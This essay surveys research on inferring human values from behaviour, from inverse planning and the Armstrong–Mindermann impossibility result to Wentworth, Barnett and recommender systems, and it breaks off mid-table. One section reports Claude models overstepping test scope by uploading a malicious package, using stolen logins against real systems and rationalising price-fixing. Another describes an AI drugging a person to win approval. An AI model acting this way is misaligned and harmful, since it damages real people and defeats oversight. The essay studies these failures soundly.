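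In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) add yes-or-no variables for beliefs such as "my home is in danger", rather than relying on a language model alone to track beliefs. They use people's actions to learn how these beliefs affect each other and what people do. This improved forecasts of behavior in real disaster evacuations.

However, people's actions can't show what such a variable means. A model in which "my home is in danger" makes people leave gives exactly the same forecasts as one in which "my home is safe" has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues used the language model's knowledge of what the words mean to choose between the two interpretations.

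### Inferring values from what a model writes

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, treat language models the way an inverse planner treats people. They told models that someone had baked a cake, and how many stars out of five the taster privately gave it. The models then chose what the taster would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted these choices with a psychological theory of politeness,

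$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}\,]\big),$$

where $u$ is the remark and $s$ the true opinion. The three terms measure how informative the remark is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The parameter $\alpha$ plays the part of $\beta$ in the Boltzmann rule.

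Models that reasoned before answering projected more concern for information and less for feelings than models that didn't. In a separate test of two smaller models during further training, the balance between these concerns seemed to depend more on the starting model than on the feedback data or training method. This suggests that much of the balance comes from earlier training, but two models are too few to be confident.

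The weights describe the models' choices, not their internal activity. A network could produce the same remarks without any internal representation of honesty or kindness. The reported weights also average over several versions of the question, some about what another person would say and some addressed to the model itself, so they mix the model's forecasts of people with its own way of speaking.

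### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues provide the clearest example of a network that predicts well without learning the process behind its data. They trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of simulated planets orbiting their suns, and it predicted the planets' next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ under Newton's law, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further to predict this force, reasoning that a network that already used Newton's law should learn the task easily, but it did badly. When they searched for a formula that matched its answers, they found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems, and three of the five formulas left out distance. A model given the true masses, positions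 and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started out treating neighboring bins as unrelated. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary coordinates, with some noise added during training. They varied how many past positions a network could use, and probed for the force and the shape of the elliptical orbit.

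| Past positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the network given two positions calculates forces, as Newton did, while the network given 100 fits an ellipse and extends it, as Kepler did. The ellipse-fitting network predicts better because its forecasts are less sensitive to noise. A researcher who probed that network only for force would have found an $R^2$ of 0.9 and might have concluded that it had learned the law of gravity. However, Liu and colleagues did not alter the representations, so their evidence about which representation each network uses is indirect.

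None of this conflicts with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which applies only to systems that cope with a wide range of changes. The orbit network only had to predict more orbits of the same kind.

### An orbit test for goals

In human behavior, a routine corresponds to the ellipse of an orbit. A network could learn a commuter's weekly routine and forecast it very well, but its forecasts would become less accurate if the station closed. Whatever makes the commuter act, such as wanting to get to work and believing that the train is running, corresponds to the force that produces the orbit.

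Shortening the input history led a network to learn about forces, but it is unlikely to do the same for goals. A planet's last two positions are enough to work out its next one, but a person's last two steps reveal little about where they are going. Varying the surroundings should work better. ToMnet's training data showed agents in a new layout each time, so it could reuse what it learned about their preferences but not any particular route. A network trained on the same people in the same streets is much less likely to separate the goal from the route.

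Researchers could adapt Vafa and colleagues' method to test for this. Suppose two commuters approach the station from opposite directions, and a shopper walks beside one of them. The researchers train the network to predict that the commuter beside the shopper would turn around on news of a canceled train, then check its predictions for the other two people. If the network groups people by goal, it should extend the prediction to the other commuter but not to the shopper. If it groups them by route, it should do the reverse. The researchers would have to learn where everyone was going by asking them, or use simulated people.

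A network might also learn only part of a goal. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict which moves could come next. Similarly, a network that forecasts walkers might represent the station door as their destination without representing why they are going there.

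## Why the same behavior fits many sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even perfect predictions of a person's behavior, in new situations as well as familiar ones, wouldn't be enough to determine what the person wants.

Two familiar difficulties would not matter for such a forecaster. The first is that doubling every number in a reward function leaves the person's best actions unchanged, which is harmless because the order of their preferences stays the same. The second is that behavior in a single setting may reveal too little. The woman may want to reach the station or may just like the street, but a perfect forecaster can predict where she would go if the street no longer led there. Its predictions still don't show how well a person turns wants into actions.

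### One smoker, four readings

Suppose a man always smokes when he is stressed and never when he is calm. In the formula $p(R) = \pi$, this behavior is his policy $\pi$, which some planner $p$ produces from some reward function $R$. Here are four pairs of planner and reward function that produce this policy.

| Reading | What he wants | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| He values his health but slips | Never to smoke | Picks the best action when calm and the worst when stressed | Keeping cigarettes out of reach when he is stressed |
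| He wants exactly what he does | To smoke only when stressed | Always picks the best action | Having cigarettes ready when he is stressed |
| He wants nothing | No outcome more than any other | Follows a fixed rule | Nothing, since all outcomes are equally good |
| He is perfectly self-defeating | To smoke only when calm | Always picks the worst action | Offering cigarettes when he is calm and hiding them when he is stressed |

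All four readings give the same forecast, so even perfect predictions can't show which is right. Watching him in more situations doesn't help either. Suppose he throws his cigarettes away before a difficult meeting. On the first reading, he does this to keep himself from slipping. Someone who holds the second can add that he likes throwing cigarettes away when he is calm. Most people would find that addition strained, but with it the second reading predicts his behavior just as well.

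### What the proofs establish

Armstrong and Mindermann first show that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces a person's actual policy. With that planner, the same behavior is compatible with loving smoking, hating it, or loving stamps.

They then consider an AI agent that acts without knowing the true reward function. Its regret is the amount of reward it misses,

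$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi},$$

where $V_R^{\pi}$ is the reward that the agent's policy can expect to earn and $V_R^{*}$ is the most that any policy could. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose it must either leave the man's cigarettes on the table or remove them, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If it simply picks one, it may lose 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1 in either case, and no strategy guarantees less. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this result in 2017 for agents that receive corrupted rewards. It is a worst case over all reward functions, including many that nobody would attribute to a person.

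When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. The last three readings in the table are "degenerate", meaning that anyone who has the policy can construct them mechanically. For example, the second reading assigns 1 point to whatever the man does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

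Now take any reading $(p, R)$ that fits. One short program turns it into the policy, by applying $p$ to $R$. Another turns the policy into a degenerate reading. If the two programs together take $c$ bits, then

$$K(\text{degenerate reading}) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

This holds even when $(p, R)$ is the simplest reading, so the degenerate readings are always within $c$ bits of the simplest. Replacing $R$ with $-R$ and making the planner do the opposite also adds only a few bits. The man who values his health but slips can thus also be read as wanting to smoke all the time and failing only when he is calm. Preferring programs that are fast as well as short doesn't solve the problem, because the fixed-rule reading runs about as fast as the policy itself.

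These proofs show that the degenerate readings are nearly the simplest, but not that they are simpler than the sensible one. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a reading's probability, so if the degenerate reading needed 20 more bits than the sensible one, it would be about a million times less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that any reading people would accept needs many more bits than the degenerate ones.

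The argument for this claim is not a proof. A full account of someone's biases has to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number raises the price they will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also requires judgments about what is rational, which people dispute. In the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

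| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits the policy | Proved |
| Regret can reach half the maximum or more | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
| Degenerate readings are among the simplest | Proved for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short; semi-formal for "reasonable" languages in general |
| The mirror-image reading is about as simple as the original | As above |
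| The reading people would accept is much more complex | Conjecture |

If brains contain a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for a person's policy might contain them too. A search for the simplest description would then find the real pair before any degenerate one. But that reward function might not match what the person values. If the smoker's brain contains something like a reward signal, it may well respond to nicotine, and he might not endorse what it rewards.

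### A reward for every forecast

Real forecasts are probabilities, and for these there is a related result that takes only a few lines to derive. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, and define

$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

A Boltzmann-rational person with this reward function and $\beta = 1$, who considers only the immediate reward, takes action $a$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(\log \pi(a \mid s))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\log \pi(a' \mid s))} = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{1} = \pi(a \mid s).$$

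Planning ahead does not change this result. For someone who plans in this way, the value of situation $s$ is $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, where $Q(s,a)$ includes the value of the situation that follows. After the last step, the value is 0 because there is nothing more to gain. At the last step, therefore, $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$ and $V(s) = \log 1 = 0$. The same calculation gives $V(s) = 0$ at every earlier step.

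If the smoker now lights up in only 80 percent of stressful moments, smoking has a reward of $\log 0.8 = -0.22$ at those moments and abstaining has a reward of $\log 0.2 = -1.61$. These rewards are the forecaster's log penalties with the sign reversed. Anyone who has a predictor can therefore derive a reward function from it, but that function only restates the forecast. It matches the interpretation that the smoker wants to do what he does, with some noise.

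If taking action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the same next state $s'$, the reward function $\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$ also fits the same behavior for any choice of $V$, because the added terms cancel from one step to the next.

### Rewards read off language models

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, apply the same mathematics to language models. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the situation. When they add up the rewards for a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the $V$ terms cancel except at the start:

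$$\hat r(y) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(y \mid x) + V(x),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model and $\alpha$ plays the part of $1/\beta$. Of two responses to the same prompt, the more probable one gets the higher reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) restates the proof and concludes that a language model implicitly constructs a reward function during its initial training. That is correct in the sense that every predictor contains one. The proof works equally well for text by careless or malicious writers.

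To connect this reward with the true one, Li and colleagues assume that the writers of the training text were Boltzmann-rational in pursuing the true reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as treating the text as near-optimal expert demonstrations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even under this assumption, nobody could recover the true reward function, because several reward functions would lead to the same text. They prove only that if the model's log-probabilities are close to the writers', its comparisons between pairs of responses will be close to those the true reward would give.

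They tested such comparisons on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. The table compares their reward with the best of four explicitly trained reward models, and with asking the same language model whether each response is good. The figures are percentages of correct choices, and guessing would score 50.

| Method | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
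|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response probability (Li and colleagues) | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Trained reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Asking the language model | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

A reward that needed no preference data did as well on average as one trained for the purpose, which the theorem alone didn't guarantee. But it barely beat guessing on math and code, and it did no better than guessing on the hard pairs.

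It is also unclear how much of the success came from predicting human text. The language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been trained further as an assistant, and may have learned from that training which responses people like. The score also differed from the one in the theory because Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight. Each token from the fiftieth onward counted only 3 percent as much as the first, so the beginning of a response affected the score far more than the rest.

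Another of their tests changed the instructions in the prompt. The reward agreed with academic preferences 77 percent of the time when the instructions were written for academic users, but only 32 percent of the time when they were written for literature and art. A forecast ought to change with the prompt, since different readers want different answers. But this means that one model has a different reward function for each prompt, and someone still has to choose the prompt.

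Li and colleagues also trained a math model to maximize its own reward, which raised its average score on five math benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. They attribute the gain to fewer compounding errors. This training also makes probable responses even more probable, which helps if the most probable answer is usually right. But it would not help the smoker, because an assistant that maximized his log-probability reward would have him smoke at every stressful moment instead of at four in five. Li and colleagues warn that a model could similarly amplify its own biases by rewarding itself for them.

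### When the model of mistakes is slightly wrong

The obvious remedy is to describe the smoker's mistakes and correct for them. Suppose that in some share $i$ of stressful moments he lights up automatically, without weighing anything, and that otherwise he chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$. If he smokes with probability $q$ when he does choose, then

$$i + (1-i)\,q = 0.8,$$

and the value he places on smoking over abstaining is $\log \frac{q}{1-q}$.

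| Share of stressful moments when he smokes automatically | Chance that he smokes when he does choose | Inferred value of smoking over abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 33% | −0.69 |
| 75% | 20% | −1.39 |

The forecast in every row is that he will smoke 80 percent of the time. An observer who estimates the automatic share at 55 percent when it is really 65 will conclude that the man mildly prefers smoking, when he would rather abstain. Researchers call this problem misspecification. The model omits or misstates part of how the person chooses, which makes the inferred reward function wrong.

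*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who knows that people have biases, but blames the wrong one, might decide that the student overvalues short-term rewards and so must enjoy long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

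The error can also be in how a person sees the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. Alice thinks of buildings as obstacles and never considers going through one, so she gets her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows she could cut through the building will infer that she prefers the restaurant.

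Rane and colleagues turned the story into simulated mazes. In the hardest case, a figure reached its preferred goal in only one maze out of three because it didn't notice the shortcuts in the others. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong preference with high confidence. A version that also inferred whether the figure noticed shortcuts got the preference right. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70 percent got this case right, and at least 98 percent got each of the easier ones right. However, the second model's task was made easier because Rane and colleagues had built in exactly what the figure might overlook.

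They also give an upper limit on the loss from ignoring how a person sees the task. The limit is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Suppose the observer's model and the person's differ by one percentage point in how likely an action is to have one result instead of another. The loss could be up to 1.8 times the largest single-step reward when $\gamma = 0.9$, and up to 198 times when $\gamma = 0.99$. Small misunderstandings can therefore cause large losses in tasks with long-term consequences.

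### Christiano's "easy" problem

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what a human wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that human would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is "easy" only because these assumptions remove every practical obstacle. Christiano thought it was still wide open, and that progress in cognitive science might show that it was badly defined.

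Christiano argues that the model of human error is "the main affair" in this kind of work. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. Doing better than the person requires separating the behavior to keep from the behavior to drop, and only the model of error makes that possible. Machine learning normally improves a model by making it more accurate, but accuracy doesn't distinguish a mistake from a preference. Christiano allows that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

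Value inference also differs in purpose from Dennett's intentional stance, which is meant for prediction. The Alignment Forum essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* proposes attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences.

### Assumptions that people share

People often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. Nearly everyone would say that the smoker values his health and that his smoking is a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their results apply to human observers too, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The two researchers call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are plausible and what counts as acting reasonably.

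Such assumptions enter through the prior probability of each planner:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

The smoker who always smokes when stressed may value his health but slip, or he may want to smoke exactly when he does. Suppose an observer thinks that 20 percent of people slip under stress and 50 percent reliably do what is best for them, and that 30 percent want never to smoke and 5 percent want to smoke only when stressed. If what people want is independent of how well they act on it, the first explanation has a prior probability of 0.06 and the second has 0.025. Either explanation makes his behavior certain, so the odds stay at 2.4 to 1 in favor of the first however long anyone watches him. An observer who thinks that only 5 percent of people slip under stress, but otherwise agrees, will favor the second by 5 to 3.

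An answer that depends on assumptions is much better than no answer, and the earlier successes of inverse planning relied on such assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm could infer a goal from a failed plan because it included a particular account of how plans fail. But the assumptions vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so a designer who builds them into a machine has to decide whose to use.

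### Learning biases from data

Researchers can try to learn people's biases instead of writing them down. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents in small mazes with rewards on some squares and penalties on others. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type also had a version that acted with random noise.

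Shah and colleagues used a neural network to model how an agent plans. Because the impossibility result rules out learning both the planner and the rewards without restrictions, they assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar mazes, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the researchers knew the rewards in some of the mazes, so they could train the network on how the agent planned there and use it to infer the rewards elsewhere. In the other, they first trained the network to plan perfectly, then adjusted its planning and the inferred rewards together to fit the agent's behavior.

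Each method's score was the percentage of the maximum reward that someone would earn by planning perfectly with the rewards it inferred. Averaged over all the agents, the version with some known rewards scored 89.5 percent, and the version that began as a perfect planner scored 86.4 percent. The same network scored 79.7 percent when it assumed Boltzmann noise and 67.0 percent when it assumed perfect planning. With none of these assumptions, it scored 2.6 percent, so the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

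Shah and colleagues also rearranged the walls and measured how well each method predicted the agent's moves in the new layout. Here are both scores for the agent that planned perfectly.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network, some rewards known | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Network, started as a perfect planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
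| Network, neither assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The network without assumptions predicted best for every type of agent, but the rewards it inferred were useless for all of them. The most accurate rewards came from the exact planner, even though it was the worst forecaster. Some of its low accuracy is probably because several moves were often equally good.

The results for learned biases are less encouraging than the averages suggest. The exact calculation scored between 87.5 and 98.9 percent for every agent without random noise, including the biased ones, so using an approximate network lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. But the exact calculation scored only 8.7 percent for the agent whose only flaw was random noise. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, designers will need to combine learning with known facts about human biases. They didn't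 test real people, whose biases probably vary more from task to task than these agents' did.

### Evidence beyond choices

Even if the smoker tells a friend every morning that he wishes he hadn't smoked, this doesn't settle what he values. The perfect forecaster had already predicted those words, and someone who holds that he wants exactly what he does can say that he also wants to express regret. His stated regret is evidence about his values only if people usually mean what they say about themselves.

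That assumption is far weaker than assuming that people act rationally, but it is enough to favor the first of the four readings. It can't settle everything, because an observer would still need to know which statements to trust, such as whether to believe what the smoker says on a calm evening or what he says with a cigarette in his hand. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's accounts of their values changed with the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases.

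The process that produces a choice can also be evidence of a person's values. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, has an excellent hand, and calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and think he will because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could check whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether it called when those chances were high or low. This works only if the program's variables represent what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain have no such names.

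## Whether a predictor's model of human values can guide an AI system

People often infer each other's values correctly, even though different values can produce the same behavior, because they share assumptions about what others want. A network trained to predict human writing might learn those assumptions. Engineers might then be able to build an AI system that acts on human values without anyone having to write those values down.

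### The hopeful case, step by step

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) describes how a predictor's model of human values could guide an AI system. He begins with a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values in some form. But nobody could use those values without knowing which patterns among the molecules represent them. Wentworth calls identifying these patterns "pointing to" values, and thinks it is harder than building a model that contains the values.

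Real networks can't track individual molecules, so they have to summarize. Some networks trained only to predict have developed a simple internal representation of trees, such as a single neuron. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant far away and drops the rest. For example, the shape of one oak's leaves helps predict what an oak across the valley is like, but the positions of its cells don't. Wentworth thinks that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gives a 70 percent chance that a broad class of predictors will end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

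Developers would then train the predictor further on data about what people want, such as ratings of its answers. If the network already represents human values, using that representation may be the easiest way to score well. Wentworth gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance if the simple representation exists. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7 to 14 percent, and his overall figure is about 10 percent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

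The comparison with trees is the weakest part of the first step, because people's behavior often doesn't show which values they would endorse on reflection, whereas every tree shows its branching pattern. Like the pedestrians' beliefs in Doering and colleagues' simulation, those values could matter a great deal and still add little to forecasts of what people do next. Wentworth later said he was more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that values themselves are.

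### Why training might select approval instead

Ratings record what raters approve of, which isn't always what is good for the user. Suppose the two differ for 1 percent of answers, such as flattering remarks about a bad business plan, and that raters are careless, so their ratings match what they would normally approve of only 55 percent of the time. The table shows how strongly a typical set of ratings would favor one explanation over another. The "unrelated goal" agrees with the raters' approval on half of the answers.

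| Number of ratings | Human values over an unrelated goal | Approval over human values |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 19,000 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10,000 | More than 10<sup>42</sup> to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 100,000 | More than 10<sup>400</sup> to 1 | 500 million to 1 |

If a network initially favored its concept of human values over its concept of approval by 10 to 1, it would still favor values after 10,000 ratings, but not after 100,000. More careful raters would make this worse. If their ratings matched their approval 90 percent of the time, 1,000 ratings would favor approval by 43 million to 1.

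According to Wentworth, the data must be good enough to distinguish human values from everything else, but too poor to reveal how the ratings came about. He warns that no data may meet both conditions. A network also might not favor values over approval to begin with, since anything that predicts people well will probably have a good concept of both.

If developers tried many training methods and kept the systems that seemed to do what people want, they would be selecting for systems that look good to them, which is the same problem again. Wentworth considers this selection the most likely way for the plan to fail, and it could happen even if the system had no intention to deceive. If the plan worked, the result would be unusually good, because an AI with a basically correct model of human values could design its successors without passing on growing errors. However, the developers couldn't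 be sure that it had worked.

### People value things as they conceive them

A woman wants her father to be happy in his care home. She judges how he is doing from their weekly video calls, and will move him if he seems miserable. To predict whether she will move him, a forecaster needs to represent how happy she thinks he is. His actual happiness matters to the forecast only if it shows on the calls. But she cares about his actual happiness, and would be horrified if an AI assistant coached him to smile on camera.

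Wentworth discusses this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Beyond what they see and hear, people care about things they infer from it, such as another person's happiness. They want these things to be real, not just to believe in them. In one example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds with visible mass graves low but doesn't notice killings that the pictures don't show, so the AI concludes that people want genocides kept out of the news.

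Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures wouldn't solve the problem, because people can't foresee everything an action will cause. Some actions may not even fit their understanding of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a medieval farmer's.

A model of human values is harder to use as a guide for an AI when people are wrong about what exists. Someone may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy. An AI that adopts this person's picture of the world will make bad predictions, but an AI with a more accurate picture will have no ghosts to make happy. On learning the truth, the person might care about honoring the dead in some other way, but the original wish doesn't determine which way.

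The problem isn't hopeless, because most of what people care about, including other people, does exist. But it means we can't assume that a model that forecasts people well also contains values an AI system can use. A model could forecast the daughter's decisions perfectly without containing anything an assistant could use to find out how her father really is.

### Barnett's challenge to the older warnings

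Long before current language models, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warned that it would be hard to tell an AI system what people want. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until it floods the room, because its objective leaves out everything else Mickey cares about.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that language models have made part of this warning look too pessimistic. GPT-4 usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett's claim is about more than whether an AI understands human values, since an AI that understood them might lie about them or stay silent. Anyone could read GPT-4's answers, so developers could ask such a model how good an outcome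 would be and expect a judgment about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, replied that he had never expected a highly capable AI to have trouble predicting human judgments. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because it makes them hard to get into an AI's preferences. He compared improving an AI's predictions to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which doesn't address the main obstacle. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes makes a similar point about people, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives.

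Barnett had already agreed that knowing what people want differs from caring about it. He and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether having a good judge of outcomes makes it easier to build an AI that cares. Barnett thinks it does, because developers would only have to get the AI to pursue the judge's score, which is a much simpler target than all of human values. Yudkowsky objects that a physical system has to produce the score, and an AI pursuing the score might take control of that system instead of bringing about good outcomes. For example, if a person presses a button to show approval, the AI could drug the person to get the button pressed. Barnett is more optimistic that human supervisors can stay in control, partly because evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it.

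Barnett seems right that overly literal obedience is not the typical failure of current language models. But the evidence that they judge outcomes well comes mostly from ordinary questions. An AI searching for the outcome that such a model scores highest would create a distribution shift by considering outcomes very unlike those in ordinary questions, and it could settle on one that the model misjudges.

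The two sides also sometimes mean different things by "human values". Barnett means the judgments that ordinary people would give. Some critics mean what people would conclude if they knew and reflected much more, and a model that answers like an average person doesn't provide those conclusions.

### Knowing better and acting worse

Some participants in the debate doubted that anyone could tell whether a language model prefers something or only predicts it. One useful kind of evidence is how a model acts when its stated judgment conflicts with its task.

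In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It also cites a simpler case from a simulated business, where Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing after earlier describing it as unethical.

In the security tests, the models had to find a hidden piece of data. They were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was connected by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly wrote that none of this was real.

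Anthropic tested that explanation by changing some of the evidence in the original record and rerunning the model from those points. When the changes made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown single results from the incident without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognize a real system. The model could therefore judge the evidence better than it did while pursuing the task.

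The other models fit this picture less well. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often, so in this case knowledge did influence action. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

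Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

The conditions were unusual because the tests told the models to attack something and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses in released products. Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. The incidents still support Yudkowsky's distinction, with a complication. Mythos 5 reached a convenient conclusion about the facts, which implied that nobody would be harmed, rather than arguing that harming strangers was acceptable. A correct representation of human values would not prevent this, because an AI applies its values to its beliefs about the situation, and the task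 can distort those beliefs.

### Recommender systems and the second bowl of chips

Recommender systems have acted on forecasts of human behavior on a very large scale for years. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts using forecasts of ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or spend at least two minutes on it. This kind of ranking treats engagement as evidence that the user wants to see the post.

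Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. They use a mathematical model to show how a platform can make this mistake even if it cares only about its users' welfare.

Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. After each post, the reflective side stays interested with probability $q$. While it is interested, a post is worth $\bar v$ to it on average. Each post also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability $p$, a post appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues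 call this quality "moreishness". The expected length of a session $T$ and its net value to the user $S$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the period when the user's reflective side is still interested. The second covers the time after that, when the user keeps scrolling but gets nothing from it. If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table uses $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

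| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Posts per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that saw sessions grow from five posts to nine couldn't tell from that increase whether users were much better off or much worse off. If it kept making the posts harder to stop reading, sessions would get longer until users suddenly quit.

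Moreish content can benefit the user if it is also more valuable. Suppose that the average value of a post is $2 + 0.8p$ instead of 2. The user is then best off at $p = 0.5$, with six posts per session and a net value of 6. Engagement is highest at about $p = 0.9$, with nearly 14 posts and a net value of zero. Raising $p$ to maximize engagement therefore helps the user at first but eventually removes all of the benefit.

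The model doesn't establish how often this happens. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence from real users. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

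The table shows how Twitter's ranking compared with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
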